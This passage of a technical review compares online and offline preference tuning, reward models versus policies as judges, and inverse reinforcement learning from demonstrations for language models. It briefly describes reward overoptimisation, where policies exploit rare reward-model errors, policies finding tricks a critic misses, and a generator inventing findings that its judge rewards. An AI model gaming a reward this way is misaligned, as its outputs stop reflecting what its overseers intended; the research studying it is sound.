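They sampled 25 summaries of each post from the cloned policy and used the ones with the highest and lowest ROUGE-L scores as a training pair. On the validation posts, offline DPO scored 0.354. A further round of online DPO scored 0.352, and a second offline pass scored 0.358. The second offline pass raised the score slightly, so a limit on the score doesn't explain why online DPO failed to improve it.

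It may have failed because its reward model was inaccurate. Two equally good summaries can use different words, and a learner can't tell from a post which words its reference contains. A table of references from the training data doesn't help with new posts. The learner can still predict how well a summary would match a typical reference, and this might depend on simple features such as length and common phrasing. The experiment made the reward harder to predict, but it is less clear that it made the learnable part more complex.

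The hypothesis predicts that online training won't help, but a poor reward model would have the same effect. To tell these explanations apart, one could measure how often the reward model ranks held-out summaries correctly, or whether using it for best-of-25 selection raises the ROUGE-L score. The paper reports neither. Finding no benefit from online training would be much more informative if the reward model were known to rank summaries well.

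The offline data also differed from those in the main experiment. Offline DPO now trained on the policy's own summaries, paired as the best and worst of 25 and labeled by the true score. This gave it the advantages that only the online method had before, except fresh samples after the first round. The online round replaced the true score with a learned estimate of it, and one could expect little benefit from that change even without assuming the hypothesis.

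On the narrower dataset, offline DPO had also trained on the policy's own samples, and a further online round still helped. So training on the policy's own samples doesn't by itself remove the benefit of further online training. This is only a partial control, because each pair came from two samples rather than 25, and the reward model learned GPT-4o's preferences, which it could infer from the post and the summary. The ROUGE-L result still doesn't show whether complexity or inaccuracy removed the benefit.

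### Varying the amount of human data

The hypothesis is about how much data each method needs, but each test so far used a fixed set of preferences. In the preprint, Swamy and colleagues also trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the human comparisons. Online DPO from the cloned policy beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points at every size they tried.

The hypothesis predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited data. The researchers argue that a gap that stays constant as the data grow doesn't contradict this, because training might find increasingly complex rewards, each still simpler than its optimal policy. They conclude that the full dataset is probably far too small to determine a good summarisation policy.

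That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. A shrinking gap would support the hypothesis, and a constant gap is compatible with it as long as the dataset counts as small. But we would also expect a constant gap if online training had some fixed advantage unrelated to the number of comparisons, such as learning from the best and worst of 25 samples.

The preprint gives only the difference in win rate. The same curves could have shown how many comparisons offline DPO needs to match online DPO, which is a more direct measure of the saving in data. For example, if each doubling of the data added three points to both win rates, a constant gap of six points would mean that offline DPO needs four times as much data. If offline DPO levelled off below the online result, no amount of data in the tested range would close the gap, and it would look less like a saving in data.

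The size of the gap also differs between the preprint and the later version. The preprint's full-dataset comparison is the same as the main comparison, for which the later version reports a gap of 6.4 points with the smaller model and 5.9 with the larger. The later version leaves out the data-size experiment and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Its remaining experiments show better results from the same data, so Swamy and colleagues are only inferring when they claim there that their method needs less data.

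### Larger models and longer answers

Later work confirms that online training often does better with larger models, but suggests that fresh samples are an important cause. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and open-ended requests from users. A program checked the final answers to the mathematics problems, and an existing reward model scored the responses to the open-ended requests.

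The runs differed in how often the model that wrote the training answers received the latest weights. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the answers, while in the fully online runs, the current model wrote them after every update. All runs in the table used the DPO loss, and runs on the same task used the same checker or reward model.

| Source of the training answers | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
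|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Starting model (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Model refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Model refreshed every update (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

(Math500 is a set of mathematics problems. On AlpacaEval 2.0 a language model, here GPT-4, judges answers to general requests, with an adjustment for length.)

The two studies use "offline" and "online" differently. In the main comparison of their summarisation study, Swamy and colleagues start online DPO from the cloned policy and train on that starting model's answers, ranked by a reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues would call that offline. They use this kind of training as their baseline, and find that what they call online training gains a further 5 points in mathematics and about 30 points on general requests.

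Needing less human preference data can't explain these further gains, because the offline and online runs used the same judge. Fresh answers must have helped the policy make better use of that judge. This is compatible with the hypothesis, which assumes that the second stage optimises the reward well, but it means the size of an online advantage is a poor measure of the generation-verification gap. On Math500, refreshing the model that generates answers only every 100 updates gave 58.9% accuracy, about the same as refreshing it after every update.

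*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, includes a control that the summarisation study lacked. It fine-tuned EuroLLM-9B with DPO on answers from another model, aya-3B, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. EuroLLM-9B had improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own answers, but with aya-3B's answers it gained at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or got slightly worse. The effect was the same whichever model supplied the outside answers, and *CroCo* concludes that the gains depend on whether the model being trained wrote the answers, rather than on their quality. This strengthens the suspicion that part of the main result on summaries came from replacing other writers' summaries with the policy's own.

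The advantage may also depend on model size. In *Aletheia* (2026), language models learned to judge code. Offline DPO trailed GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, by 23.27 points in best-of-n selection for models with 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 6.65 points for models with 14 billion. At the smallest size, the offline model chose worse than chance. The gap remained at every size tested, but results from models as small as those in the summarisation study may exaggerate it. Part of the gap could also come from the different losses that DPO and GRPO use.

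In these experiments the trained model is itself a verifier, and it still learned better online. The usual explanation, that a simple verifier guides a more complex generator, can still apply. A verification task can have a generation-verification gap when the model reasons at length in writing before it gives a verdict, because checking the verdict can be simpler than generating that reasoning.

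None of these three studies tried to repeat the two tests designed to remove the gap. Shi and colleagues present their theoretical examples as support for the hypothesis, but these examples are constructed tasks. The evidence that online training loses its advantage when the reward is as complex as the policy still comes from one 1.4-billion-parameter model, tested on two-word summaries and on a score that depends on text the model can't see.

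## Why policies judge worse than reward models

On the summarisation task, reward models ranked unseen summaries better than policies trained on the same comparisons, and picked better summaries in best-of-n selection. Swamy and colleagues infer that the reward is the simpler function to learn. Razin, Lin and colleagues find a similar difference in other models but reject that explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). They argue that a policy's score depends too much on the exact words of an answer.

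### Two scores from the same network

A language model turns the text it reads into a list of numbers called a hidden representation. A reward model reads the prompt and the whole answer, takes the final representation h, and multiplies it by a list of learned weights u:

score = u · h.

A policy computes next-token probabilities one step at a time, by comparing the current representation with a separate weight vector for each token in its vocabulary. As in DPO, its score for an answer is a constant β times the difference between the answer's log probability under the policy and under the reference policy.

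Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so what a reward model learns from one answer carries over to paraphrases of it. A policy has separate weights for "yes" and "sure", so less of what it learns about one carries over to the other.

### What one training step changes

Razin and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which the representations stay fixed and only the final weights change. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B. A small training step changes the reward model's score for a new answer C in proportion to

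h(C) · (h(A) − h(B)).

The score rises if C's representation is more aligned with A's than with B's, whatever words C contains.

What a policy learns from a comparison depends on the exact words compared. Suppose a prompt has four one-word answers, and the policy starts by giving "yes" a probability of 40%, "sure" 30%, "no" 20% and "never" 10%. Raters prefer "yes" to "no". In arbitrary units, one small training step raises the score of "yes" by 0.8 and lowers the score of "no" by 1.2. The scores of "sure" and "never" both fall by 0.2, because the probabilities must sum to one. These two scores change by equal amounts however long training continues, so the policy never learns to favor "sure" over "never".

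Razin and colleagues prove this for one-token answers in general. If two tokens never appeared as answers in training, the policy's accuracy at ranking them stays at 50%. A reward model trained on "yes" and "no" can rank the unseen answers "sure" and "never" correctly if the network already represents "sure" much like "yes" and "never" much like "no".

With longer answers, training on one answer changes the policy's score for another by a sum of effects, one for each pair of positions in the two answers. Where the contexts are similar, matching tokens move the new answer's score in the right direction, but different tokens can move it in the wrong one. So when training favours one answer, a good answer that expresses the same meaning in unfamiliar words can lose score.

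### Paraphrases, translations and unfamiliar subjects

In a small test of this prediction, reward models and policies learned to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree. Training used four wordings of agreement and four of disagreement. Both were 100% accurate on new statements with the same wordings. With new wordings, the reward models stayed at 100% but the policies fell to about 2%.

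A policy that had learned nothing about the new wordings would score about 50%, so something made these policies prefer the wrong answers. They may have learned to avoid answers starting with "My", because half of the disagreeing answers in training began with "My judgement". The new agreeing answers began with "My response", so the policies would then rate the right answers lower. That would be a clear case of relying on wording, but the 2% figure may be specific to these templates.

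The larger experiments used six networks with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of models was trained on 2,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, and another on 1,000 comparisons of solutions to math problems. The table shows how often each kind of model ranked unseen pairs correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Reward model | Policy as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
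| Chat | Chat, translated into French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Chat, translated into Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same mathematics dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model with the same learning rate until they ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. Different learning rates therefore can't explain the gap here, though they might in the summarisation study. The gap also remained when Razin and colleagues removed the reference policy from the policy's score, and when they based the reward model's score on the average of the answer's token representations instead of the last one.

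The mathematics results fit their explanation well, since the policies fell almost to chance on solutions from another source. The chat results fit less well. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of both kinds of model by between six and seven points, so the gap stayed at about 11 points. Translation, which changes nearly every word, narrowed the gap to 3 points in French and 5 in Spanish. Most of the gap on chat was already there with the original wording. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test answers also express familiar kinds of content in new words. That is plausible, but a simpler reward function would produce the same gap.

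Policies trained on chat outperformed reward models by about 10 points on mathematics and code. Neither explanation predicts this. If reward models had simply come closer to the true standard of quality, they should have done better on new subjects too. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

They also trained language models to say whether an answer is correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. These models ranked 71.4% of the ordinary chat pairs correctly, much closer to the reward models than to the policies. So scores based on token probabilities can generalise well, and the difficulty arises when the score comes from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

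### Verifying without generating

Razin and colleagues also challenge the generation-verification explanation directly. On one version of that explanation, a policy judges badly because it has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. They prove that it doesn't. A policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one while its probability of producing a correct answer grows by at most a factor of

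e^(δ/β).

With β = 1 and a margin of three points, the factor is about 20. If the starting model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, a policy can become a perfect verifier and still solve it only about 20 times in a billion.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is NP-complete. They trained billion-parameter Pythia models on 1,000 comparisons of valid and invalid routes through ten-point networks. On new networks, the policies ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the reward models 98.0%. But the policies produced no valid routes when given one attempt at each of the 1,200 training and test networks.

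Razin and colleagues limit their conclusion to ranking accuracy. They accept that a generation-verification gap may help explain why online fine-tuning produces better policies than DPO. But the ranking results were the summarisation study's best evidence that something other than interaction had an effect, so the challenge still matters for Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis.

### A reply to the challenge

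Swamy and colleagues do not appear to have answered this argument in print. Their strongest reply would be that the theorem matters only when the starting model almost always fails.

The same formula also gives a lower limit on the policy's odds of producing a correct answer. If the policy scores every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one, those odds must be at least e^(δ/β) times the starting model's. For example, if the starting model is right 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. A factor of 20 raises them to at least 20 to 9, so the policy is right at least about 69% of the time. On a task that the starting model can sometimes do, such as summarisation, a policy therefore can't become a verifier in this strong sense without becoming a much better generator.

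The reply can go further, because the hypothesis is about how complicated a function the policy has to learn, not about whether it ends up producing good answers. A policy's logits encode Q-values, so its score for an early token has to reflect how the answer may continue. Suppose a correct answer earns 3 points, a wrong one earns nothing, and the penalty for leaving the reference policy has a weight of 1. If the reference completes a partial answer correctly with probability p, the value of that partial answer is

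log(1 + p(e³ − 1)).

This is about 2.4 when p is one half and about 0.00002 when p is one in a million. When the reference rarely succeeds, the values are nearly flat until the answer is almost complete, so the policy has little planning to learn. Such a task is a poor test of whether planning makes policies harder to learn.

The experiment with routes also used a fixed number of comparisons, and both policies and reward models came close to perfect accuracy. It shows that a policy can learn to verify without learning to generate, though a policy may still need more data than a reward model to do so.

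The reply doesn't account for the evidence about wording. Razin and colleagues' theorem applies to one-token answers, where there is nothing to plan and Swamy and colleagues expect no gap. In the test with agreeing and disagreeing answers, a single word decided each answer, yet the gap was 98 points. Even so, the policy is the more complex model in Razin and colleagues' simplified analysis. If a representation has 2,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the reward model learns 2,000 weights and the policy learns 100 million. But the extra complexity comes from the vocabulary and would exist even if judging the task were no easier than doing it.

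Both causes could operate at once. To help separate them, researchers could measure ranking accuracy on answers of increasing length while keeping the overlap in wording between training and test answers constant. A gap due to planning should grow with length, while a gap due to wording should already appear in the shortest answers.

### When the policy or the reward class is too small

Shi and colleagues approach the question from what each class of models can express. Their examples use three answers, two good and one bad. Suppose a good answer earns 1 point and the bad one earns nothing, the reference policy gives each the same probability, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1. A restricted class must place the bad answer exactly halfway between the two good ones, in reward for a reward model and in log probability for a policy. With unlimited comparisons, the final policies have these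 values (reward minus penalty):

| Which class has the restriction | Reward model first | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Reward only | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If the restriction applies only to the policy, the two-stage method learns the true reward. Its policy then avoids the bad answer by putting almost all its probability on one good answer. DPO instead stays at the reference policy, because raising the first good answer above the bad one pushes the second good answer below it by the same amount, and the comparisons count against the second change as strongly as they support the first.

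If only the reward model is restricted, the same conflict makes it give all three answers the same score, so reinforcement learning has no differences in reward to learn from. In this case, DPO can fit the comparisons exactly.

When the two classes are restricted differently, either method can do better. When they share the same restriction, the two methods tie, but DPO can beat both if raters compare new answers from the current policy as it trains. In one example, with a KL weight of 1 and rewards of 24, 12 and 0, this online version reaches a value of about 20.3, compared with 15.6 for the other two. The gain comes from new human judgements, which ordinary online fine-tuning with a fixed reward model doesn't collect.

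Shi and colleagues checked the main cases with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another network as the true reward. The two-stage method did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and used the true reward, but worse when they froze most of the reward model and trained the whole policy.

These differences don't shrink as the data grow, so they can't be explained by one method needing less data. They offer a separate explanation for the advantage of online fine-tuning, which is that when the policy class can't express the best policy, knowing the reward helps the learner choose a good compromise. Swamy and colleagues' theorem assumes this problem doesn't arise.

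### How a sparse reward becomes a dense policy

Shi and colleagues' result for limited data is closer to the simplicity hypothesis. In their two-token task, a reward that depends on few features leads to a policy that depends on many.

Suppose the first token has four features, x₁ to x₄, and directly earns 2x₁. The second token earns an amount that depends on which token it is, plus

x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ + x₄.

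In their construction, the representation of the finished answer already contains this sum as a single number. A reward model can use that number directly and only has to learn that x₁ has a weight of 2. The policy must choose the first token before the finished answer exists, so its logits have to include the value of what follows. To compute that value, it must learn the weights 3, −1, 3 and 1.

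This supports the simplicity account, but only as an existence proof. Razin and colleagues object that it requires unusual reward models and an estimation method tailored to the particular reward.

The two theories also make different assumptions about tokens. In Shi and colleagues' model, similar tokens can share features and therefore weights, so wording alone doesn't cause problems. Razin and colleagues give each token its own weights, as the last layer of a real language model does.

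Shi and colleagues also trained reward models and DPO policies on between 1,000 and 9,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. The reward models' advantage appeared as the number of comparisons fell. Varying the number of comparisons tests the claim about data more directly than using a dataset of fixed size, but it doesn't identify the cause, because a policy that relies on wording would also need more examples to cover enough different wordings.

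### When optimisation finds the reward's errors

Whichever account is right, rare errors in a reward model can dominate the output of a policy trained on it. Suppose the reference policy's answers all deserve the same score, and the reward model scores 99.9% of them correctly but overrates the other 0.1% by 10 points. With a KL weight of 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an overrated answer by about 22,000, so overrated answers make up about 96% of its output.

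In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues measured this effect by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human raters. As a policy moved away from its starting point to please a learned reward model, its gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell. In later work, researchers write the curve for reinforcement learning as

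gain = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and the amount of preference data. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.3, the peak comes at a divergence of about 106, and by about 786 the policy is no better than when it started.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it still has this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits the win rates of directly trained policies. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which can fit the comparisons and still be the wrong thing to reward. Correcting for length didn't remove the over-optimisation.

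A rule for how the peak rises with the number of comparisons would be the most useful result for the claim about data. Gao and colleagues varied that number but found no clean rule. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes this and still describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal.

Shi and colleagues' 2026 theory explains part of the difficulty by comparing ordinary reward training with what would most improve the resulting policy. The policy's quality depends on errors in the score differences between answers that the policy itself produces. Ordinary training instead uses answers in the dataset and corrects errors in predicted probabilities. If two answers truly differ by 5 points and the reward model predicts a difference of 8, its predicted probability that the better answer wins is nearly 100% instead of 99.3%. The correction is about one seventieth as strong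 as when the model predicts a difference of 3 between equally good answers, although both errors are 3 points.

The saving in their two-token task also shrinks when they measure the policy instead of the reward. A policy can give high probability to answers that the comparisons provide little information about, so the bound on its shortfall includes an extra factor of √d, where d is now the number of features. With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, the bounds guarantee that the impractical reward learner produces a better policy than DPO only between about 1 million and 14 million comparisons, ignoring constants. For the practical learner, they guarantee no advantage at any number of comparisons. Proving that the reward takes less data to learn therefore doesn't show that a good policy takes less data too.

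### Preferences that form a cycle

Sometimes there is no correct reward to learn. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A separate reward could describe each rater perfectly. But two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A single reward that matched these majorities would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible.

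If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. It therefore predicts a 50% chance for every comparison, although the true figure is 67% in one direction. More comparisons or a larger network would not fix this, and DPO has the same problem.

Swamy proposes treating the choice as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the answer that raters prefer. Such a game always has an equilibrium, which self-play can find. In this example, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a probability of one third, and no other policy would win more than half its comparisons against it. Learning to compare two answers may still be easier than learning to write one, but the verifier then has to take both answers as input instead of assigning each its own reward.

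## Results with demonstrations in language models and robots

The closest tests of Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis used preference data, but the original case for learning a reward was about demonstrations. Several groups have now trained language models and simulated robots on the same demonstrations in both ways, by copying them and by learning a reward from them. (For language models, researchers usually call behavioural cloning supervised fine-tuning.) Learning a reward often gives the higher score. That alone doesn't show that the reward was easier to learn, because at least four things could produce a higher score:

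- The reward may be a simpler object than the policy.
- The learner may benefit from interaction, because it trains on its own attempts.
- It may use more computation, in training or when it answers.
- It may have extra information, such as a simulator, a stronger model's opinion or a rule for checking answers.

Only a simpler reward would be evidence of a generation-verification gap.

### Earlier attempts and what followed

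Sun and van der Schaar (2024) tried a cautious version of IRL for language models, as described in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026). They trained a classifier to tell a cloned model's outputs from those of the same model before cloning, then kept the classifier fixed and used it to pick the best of several answers from the cloned model. Comparing two versions of one model reduces the risk that the classifier learns only to recognise an answer's source. Also in 2024, Wulfmeier and colleagues studied scalable IRL methods as an alternative to maximum likelihood for language models.

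Later methods play the full game, in which the reward keeps changing along with the policy.

### A reward that knows the final answer

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use demonstrations that include the expert's written reasoning. Their reward model is a language model that reads the question and the reasoning up to a given token, and estimates the probability that the solution is good. A classifier trained only to tell the expert's solutions from the policy's might learn just the expert's style, so the good training examples are the expert's solutions and any of the policy's that reach the expert's final answer. The bad examples are the policy's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors added.

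After a warm-up for the reward model, training alternates three reward-model updates with one policy update. The policy update uses GRPO, which samples several solutions to each question (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

The tests covered school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason, with about 7,000 training questions). Each cell below gives the accuracy after cloning, then after training with the version of the learned reward that scores only the last token of a solution.

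| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.1% / 85.8% | 66.6% / 80.6% | 76.6% / 90.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.1% / 48.5% | 47.2% / 43.3% | 53.9% / 55.6% |
| MedReason | 65.4% / 67.1% | 79.5% / 77.6% | 67.4% / 68.9% |

The learned reward did better than cloning in seven of the nine cases, but only the gains on GSM8K are large compared with the uncertainty of about two points in each figure. Cloning did better in the other two cases, both with Llama. Scoring every token made training less stable, and Qwen2.5-7B trained this way reached only 38.4% on GSM8K, far below the cloned model.

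Extra information probably explains much of the gain on GSM8K. In a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 31% without the rule about matching final answers and 56% with it. The demonstrations include the expert's answers, but the cloner isn't trained to exploit the fact that other solutions with the same final answer are probably also right. It could be, by sampling its own solutions and training on those that match the expert's answer. A comparison with that kind of cloner would show what the reward model itself adds. On the multiple-choice tasks, ChatGPT-5.2 was a further source of information because it wrote the faulty solutions.

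The comparison also omits the models as they were before training. Cloning short human solutions may have made the models worse, in which case part of the gap would come from harm that the other method avoided. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) found such a decline in *Escaping the Verifier*, where cloning lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics from 44.2% to 42.3%.

Cai and colleagues' own method, RARO, uses demonstrations that contain only final answers. Its critic sees a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. The critic writes out its reasoning, then either picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. A single language model is trained with GRPO to act as both policy and critic. Half of the critic's examples include policy answers from earlier rounds, which stops the policy from returning to tricks that the critic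 no longer detects.

Because the critic can declare a tie, the expert's answer works much like an answer key. On mathematics, the critic earns 1 point for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so it should declare a tie unless its chance of picking correctly is above 55%. The policy earns 1 point if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. If the policy gives the same answer as the expert, the critic can't tell them apart and should declare a tie, which earns the policy 0.6. If the answers differ and the critic picks the expert's 80% of the time, the policy earns only 0.2 on average. The policy therefore does better by matching the expert, even without a program that checks answers.

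With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RARO reached 41.3% accuracy on these problems, and cloning reached 35.7%. When the critic judged each answer alone instead of beside the expert's, RARO's accuracy fell to 36.9%. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so this version shows little sign of an advantage over cloning.

### Room to reason

Cai and colleagues trained on about 131,000 Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines four numbers to make 24, and about 103,000 mathematics problems from the DeepMath dataset. GPT-5 supplied the Countdown solutions. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, using a separate judge that receives the question and a single answer but never the reasoning. The policy's reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer is a reference answer.

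The table compares both methods with cloning and with reinforcement learning from a program that checks answers exactly.

| Task | Source | Cloning | Learned reward | Exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (1.5 billion parameters) | Cai and colleagues | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath (7 billion parameters) | Cai and colleagues | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | Bou and colleagues | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
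| Countdown in a code file | Bou and colleagues | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Molecular formulas | Bou and colleagues | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

(Bou and colleagues trained longer with the learned reward than with the exact checker, which may account for its small leads in multiplication and in Countdown.)

In all these tasks, the cloned model learned to answer immediately because the demonstrations contained no reasoning. The other models could write out their work first. Multiplying two four-digit numbers in one step is very hard for a language model, but much easier when it can write intermediate steps. The difference between 0.5% and 94.9% therefore comes mainly from how much computation the models could do before answering.

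Cai and colleagues varied the token limit for reasoning on Countdown. The cloned model scored 40.7% at every limit. RARO scored 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens, which was worse than cloning, but 40.9% with 512 and 54.4% with 2,048. The RARO model trained at 2,048 tokens reached 61.3% when the limit was raised to 4,096, without further training.

A cloner that reasons before it answers faces a computational problem. The probability that it gives the expert's answer is a sum over every text it might write first, and there are far too many to add up. Cai and colleagues avoid the sum by starting from the soft-optimal policy for a reward r and a reference policy π_ref:

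probability of an answer = π_ref(answer) exp(r(answer)/β) / Z,

where β is the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference. To make the expert's answers more probable under this formula, one changes the reward's parameters in the direction

(1/β) × (average gradient of r on the expert's answers − average gradient of r on the policy's answers).

Samples are enough to estimate both averages. RARO thus approximates maximum likelihood for a policy with hidden reasoning, apart from its pairwise comparisons and ties, which the derivation doesn't cover. The derivation gives a reason to learn a reward even if the reward is no simpler than the policy, because learning one makes an otherwise infeasible computation possible.

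Another of their baselines uses reinforcement learning without a critic, favouring reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable under the model. On DeepMath, it reached 49.3% with a 7-billion-parameter model, so practice and reasoning without a critic gave nearly half of RARO's advantage over cloning. On Countdown, it scored only 2.2%. Cai and colleagues suspect that the starting model was too weak at these puzzles for its probabilities to be informative.

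DeepMath also includes worked solutions, but no method received them. The comparison is therefore fair for tasks where only final answers are available, but it doesn't show how RARO compares with behavioral cloning of good reasoning.

Cloning won clearly on the molecular formula task, in which the model reads a molecule's structure, written as a string of characters, and counts its atoms. Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning matters less here than in the other tasks. Cloning even beat reinforcement learning with the exact checker by 27 points. The reinforcement learning policy was worse even though its verifier was perfect and didn't have to be learned from demonstrations, so the difficulty lay in getting from the reward to the policy.

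The learned reward did better than the exact checker on this task, perhaps because it gives partial credit. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers. If all of a model's attempts at a molecule are wrong, the checker gives each one 0 and the model learns nothing, but the learned reward may still score a nearly correct answer above one that is far off.

### The size of the judge

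If a good judge is simpler than a good generator, a small network might be enough for it. In the summarisation study, the smallest reward model chose summaries about as well as the largest. Bou and colleagues found the opposite. They kept the generator fixed and varied only the judge:

| Task | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 86.1% (0.6 billion parameters) | 94.9% (4 billion) |
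| Countdown in a code file | 71.8% (1.7 billion) | 87.8% (32 billion) |
| Molecular formulas | 77.3% (8 billion) | 81.6% (32 billion) |

They conclude that some tasks need a judge substantially larger than the generator to match training with an exact checker.

This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is about how many examples a learner needs, not how many parameters it has. The judge was also at a disadvantage, because it had to give its verdict in a single token while the generator could reason at length. Checking a product or an arithmetic expression also takes computation, and a larger network can do more of it in one pass. When Cai and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their small critic, it declared a tie every time and the policy stopped learning.

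A large judge also adds knowledge of arithmetic and chemistry that it learned before it was trained on any demonstrations, and the cloned model had no access to that knowledge. A fairer comparison would use the large network with the cloned model too, for example to choose among the cloned model's answers.

### Writing without an answer key

Poems have no single correct answer, so the rule about matching answers can't explain an improvement in poetry. Cai and colleagues trained models on about 40,000 published poems, each paired with a prompt GPT-5 had written to fit it. GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter RARO model's poem to the human one 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the cloned model of the same size. The gap was smaller for the 1.5-billion-parameter models, at 7.8% and 2.3%.

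Bou and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from the title alone, with a 235-billion-parameter model as the judge. Five other language models then compared a real abstract with a generated one and had to pick out the generated one. They were wrong 35% of the time when the generator had been trained with the learned reward, and 4% of the time when it had been trained by behavioral cloning. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Human readers with biomedical training were wrong 55% of the time for the generator trained with the learned reward, and 44% of the time for the same generator before training.

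In both cases a simple reward could be part of the explanation, but so could practice and the chance to plan before writing. In the grant experiment, the knowledge of a judge seven times the generator's size could also have contributed. That experiment measures only how closely the abstracts resemble real ones. The generator is given only the title, so any preliminary findings it mentions are invented, and the judge rewards them if they resemble findings in a real proposal.

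### Ranking answers with the learned reward

Best-of-n selection takes more computation, but it tests the learned reward more directly because it removes any benefit the policy gets from training against that reward.

Using Fanconi and colleagues' rewards to choose among 16 solutions per question beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 combinations of model, task and reward type. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the unstable GSM8K model that had fallen to 38.4%, but its accuracy remained below the cloned model's. Fanconi and colleagues also used reward models based on other networks to rank solutions from a cloned Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy rose in all 18 combinations, by up to 13.0 points, so the rewards can help a cloned policy too.

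These rewards may not have learned what makes a particular kind of solution correct. A Llama reward model trained on medical questions improved the choice of GSM8K solutions by 12.1 points, as much as one trained on GSM8K. Both may have learned general signs of sound reasoning, many of which the network probably encoded before it was trained on demonstrations. Voting for the most common answer, which needs no reward, also became more accurate with more samples, but weighting the votes by the reward worked best overall.

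The rewards can sometimes locate a mistake. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the Llama model that scores every token, the drop came within one token of the error in 65.8% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the faulty solutions in the model's training data contained the same kinds of error, so this result doesn't show that the model would find unfamiliar ones.

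RARO's critic ranks answers by a knockout tournament. Ranking 16 answers takes 15 matches with four verdicts each, or 60 rounds of written reasoning. The tournament raised accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4% for the largest model, and from 41.6% to 53.6% for the smallest. Both answers in a match come from the policy, so the critic no longer has the expert's answer to compare with. Since accuracy still rose, the critic had learned something about judging mathematics or could use what the model already knew. The tournament did not improve the largest model's poems, whose win rate stayed at 25.0%. Perhaps training had already made them about as good as the critic could recognise.

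Distinguishing an expert's answers from a policy's can be much easier than ranking the policy's own answers. Wiliński and colleagues trained rewards that scored a demonstration above another model's sample in 83% of pairs for answers meant for adults and 91% for answers meant for children. When these rewards were used to choose the best of 16 samples, the chosen answer beat a random one only 58% of the time, excluding ties. The samples were quite similar, which may have left little to choose between.

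### Changing the number of demonstrations

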